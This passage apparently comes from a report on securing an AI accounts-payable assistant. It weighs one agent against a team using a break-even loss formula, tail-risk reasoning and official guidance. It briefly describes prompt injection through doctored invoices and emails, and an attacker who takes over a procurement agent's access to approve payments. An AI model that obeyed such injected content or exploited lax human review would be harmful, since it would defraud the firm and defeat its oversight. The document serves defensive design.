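Human approval also needs testing. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, since very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean reviewers are approving without looking. The office could occasionally plant a false payment in the queue, with the payment disabled, and see whether anyone catches it.

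### The break-even rule

A team is worth its cost when its added benefit exceeds the added expected loss plus the added monitoring cost. For attacks, the rule per run is

B > q × d × L + M

where:

- **B** is the team's added benefit, after paying for its extra model use.
- **q** is the share of runs that attackers target.
- **d** is the increase in attack success rate from using a team.
- **L** is the loss from each successful attack.
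- **M** is the added cost of monitoring.

IMDA similarly tells organisations to weigh the likelihood and impact of harm against the benefits, but gives no formula.

All the figures in the following example are invented. A firm runs the assistant 100,000 times a year, and attackers target 100 of those runs. Their success rate is two percentage points higher against a team, so the team lets through two more attacks a year. If each costs $20,000, the added loss per run is

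0.001 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $0.40

If each costs only $20, the added loss is

0.001 × 0.02 × $20 = $0.0004

Monitoring can cost more than the smaller of these. With the false-alarm figures from the earlier monitoring example, a team produces 205 more false alarms per 10,000 runs than a single agent. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, clearing them costs about $0.07 a run. Suppose the team's added benefit is $0.25 a run. The net gain is then

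$0.25 − $0.40 − $0.07 = −$0.22

for the $20,000 loss, and about +$0.18 for the $20 loss. The two designs break even at a loss of

($0.25 − $0.07) / (0.001 × 0.02) = $9,000

per successful attack.

Ordinary mistakes need a separate term because they can happen in any of the 100,000 runs. If the team made one more mistake per 1,000 runs and each cost $50 to fix, that would add another $0.05 per run. If it made fewer mistakes, the saving would count as a benefit.

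### How the answer changes with the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the example with the $20,000 loss:

| Change | Added loss per run | Net gain per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | −$0.22 |
| 10 attacks a year | $0.04 | +$0.14 |
| 1,000 attacks a year | $4.00 | −$3.82 |
| Attack success 0.5 points higher with a team | $0.10 | +$0.08 |
| Attack success 5 points higher with a team | $1.00 | −$0.82 |
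| Attack success 1 point lower with a team | −$0.20 | +$0.38 |
| Loss of $5,000 per success | $0.10 | +$0.08 |

Changing any one input within its plausible range can reverse the decision. The number of attacks is probably the hardest input to estimate, because past attempts may have gone unnoticed and attackers may send many more once one works. The office can measure the difference in attack success, but reliably detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 780 tasks.

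The office can control the size of the loss more than any other factor. A limit in the payments software that cuts the loss from $20,000 to $5,000 makes the net gain positive, even without a better estimate of how often attacks happen. The limit would also help a single agent, so the office should add it before comparing the designs.

### Why averages fail for rare, very large losses

Under the break-even rule, two extra successful attacks every year count the same as 49 years with none followed by one in which all 100 attacks succeed. Both average $40,000 a year, but the second pattern costs $2 million in a single year. Such clustering is a real possibility when every run uses the same model and instructions, because a doctored invoice that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

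A team can also be the better choice on average while exposing the firm to a loss it could not survive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the only added loss from a team is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million. That averages $10,000 a year, or $0.10 a run. With the same benefit and monitoring cost as before, the team is better by $0.08 a run, or $8,000 a year. If losing $10 million would bankrupt the firm, that gain is poor compensation for a roughly 1% chance of bankruptcy over ten years.

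The firm also could not rely on experience to correct a bad estimate in time. Even if the true chance were ten times higher than estimated, the firm would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without the loss.

The firm should therefore first decide the largest loss it could survive and reject any design that could cause a larger one, whatever that design's average loss. It should use the break-even rule only to choose among the remaining designs. This order is a judgement, but it fits the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

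The payroll example in IMDA's framework applies such a limit. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer before each monthly run. Secure hardware blocks any action the director has not authorised, including one caused by a misleading prompt.

### Official guidance and the number of agents

NIST treats single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate use cases but has not yet published controls for either. It is adapting SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, to different kinds of AI. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases, and the only draft available there was an outline for predictive AI. (The title follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use.) NIST's *COSAiS Use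 Cases* describes the two in almost the same way, except that the multi-agent description adds agents working together and coordinating their actions. NIST does not rank either design as riskier in these descriptions.

The six cyber security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, warn that every component gives attackers another way in, and that a mistaken payment is hard to explain when several agents contributed to it. But they recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. In a later notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that operators may need a way to halt an agent while it is running.

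Singapore's IMDA is the most explicit in treating the number of agents as a risk factor. It lists "system complexity" among the factors that make harm more likely, and contrasts one agent following a sequence with several that interact. But it notes that researchers are still studying whether teams of agents create new kinds of risk. For teams, it recommends structured messages and limited shared memory.

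**Australia's AI guidance** focuses more on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents interact in an open environment with no central authority. Design B is in the first tier however many specialists it has, because one firm can change or stop any of them. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, a summary for Australia's National AI Centre, stresses that individually safe agents may not be safe together, so even a firm that owns all its agents should test them as a system.

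**The EU AI Act** classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not how many agents it uses. The European Commission confirms that the Act applies to agents. Arthur Cox, a law firm, lists the uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk, including employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Paying a company's suppliers is not among them, so the accounts-payable assistant probably is not high-risk. An assistant that screened job applicants probably would be, and splitting the screening among several agents should not change that.

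Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2, 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

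A firm that may fall under the Act could start with the inventory it made for security. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic task is to list everything an agent can do, the data it handles and the systems it connects to, and that classifying the architecture matters less. It also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That would be a problem for either design, but Design B has more agents to trace.

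### One agent or separate agents for high-risk work

The official texts support both sides of the dispute over whether high-risk work should default to a single agent or to separate agents. A single agent has fewer parts to attack and trace, while separate agents can keep strangers' emails away from the agent that makes payments.

Some of the official support for using separate agents is weaker than it looks. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow rules over one "all-powerful" agent, but its advice is about OpenClaw, an assistant with few security controls by default. The comparison is between an unrestricted single agent and a restricted team, so the benefit may come mostly from the restrictions.

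The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a firm that lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool gains all that access, changes contracts and approves payments. The agencies blame excessive permissions, weak identity controls and other agents' unquestioning trust in the procurement agent. Adding specialist agents with equally broad access and the same trust would not have helped.

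The choice of design depends mainly on whether ordinary software can recognise the harmful action. If it can, separation adds little. But software cannot easily verify that a new supplier is genuine or reliably detect a confidential price in a reply, so separation may be the only reliable protection in such cases.

Even then, a person or a simple program could take the reader's structured output and carry out the action. High-risk work should therefore separate permissions by default, but a firm should add a second agent only if neither a person nor a simple program can carry out the action. This recommendation is a judgement and assumes that the firm enforces the separation.

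### Three versions of the accounts-payable assistant

The five questions give a different tier for each version:

| Question | Drafting replies | Paying known suppliers | Paying new suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | A confusing reply, under $500 (low) | $10,000, a weekly limit per payee (middle) | A $20,000 invoice and any that follow (high) |
| Can the firm undo it? | Yes, by deleting the draft (low) | Partly, if the supplier returns the money (middle) | Probably not (high) |
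| Whose text does it read? | Anyone's (high) | Anyone's (high) | Anyone's (high) |
| What can it do by itself? | Write drafts (low) | Pay within limits in code (middle) | Add a payee and pay it (high) |
| People harmed | One or two (low) | One or two (low) | One or two (low) |
| **Tier** | **Low** | **Middle** | **High** |

For drafting replies, the office should use one agent that can read the current email thread and the records of the supplier involved but cannot send anything. A doctored email could still produce a misleading draft, but a clerk reads each draft before sending it. If a successful attack costs about $20, a team of agents adds negligible risk, so the choice depends on quality and cost. The office could use a team if the team wrote noticeably better replies, but there is little reason to expect this when each reply depends on one short thread.

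The agent belongs in the low tier only if it cannot read other suppliers' contracts. If it could, a draft might reveal a competitor's price, and the worst loss could easily exceed $500.

To pay known suppliers, the office should use Design A with a new copy for each email and one payment per copy. The payments software should enforce the payee list, the purchase-order check and the weekly limit of $10,000 per payee. A person should still approve any payment above $5,000 and any change to a supplier's bank details.

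The break-even rule slightly favours a team here. With a loss of $5,000 per successful attack and the other invented figures unchanged, the team gains $0.08 a run. But that gain disappears if the team's attack success rate is more than 3.6 points higher, because

$0.18 / (0.001 × $5,000) = 0.036

The 220-task test can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so it could easily miss a smaller difference that would reverse the decision. The assumed benefit of $0.25 is also generous, since a supervisor made almost no difference on the office tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. The office should therefore keep the single agent unless its own tests show a larger benefit.

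When an agent pays new suppliers, the payee list offers no protection, because the job is to add someone to it. The loss may also go well beyond one invoice, because once a fraudster is on the list, later payments look like payments to a known supplier.

The agent should extract the supplier's name, account number and sum into fixed fields, and have no access to the payee list or the payments tool. A member of staff should then call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email, and a second person should approve the new entry. Ordinary software can then make the payment. Later invoices from the supplier belong in the middle tier. This arrangement provides the separation that makes Design B attractive, but with only one agent and no supervisor.

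The office might want a second agent to check the new supplier against a company register. That agent could report to the person approving the entry, again without access to payments. If the supplier uses its own agent to send invoices or answer questions, the firm no longer controls every agent involved. Solomon advises firms dealing with anonymous agents to assume that an attack is possible and to limit what their own agent can reach.

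**When to repeat the assessment.** A small change can move a job to another tier even if the number of agents stays the same. If the office let the drafting assistant send its own replies, the job would move from the low tier to the middle one, because nobody could recall the replies. In the EU, the firm would probably also have to tell suppliers that they were dealing with an AI, under transparency rules that the European Commission says apply from August 2, 2026. IMDA recommends reviewing a system when its model, tools or business context changes, with a fuller review for larger changes. The office should answer the five questions again at each review and whenever someone asks to raise a payment limit.
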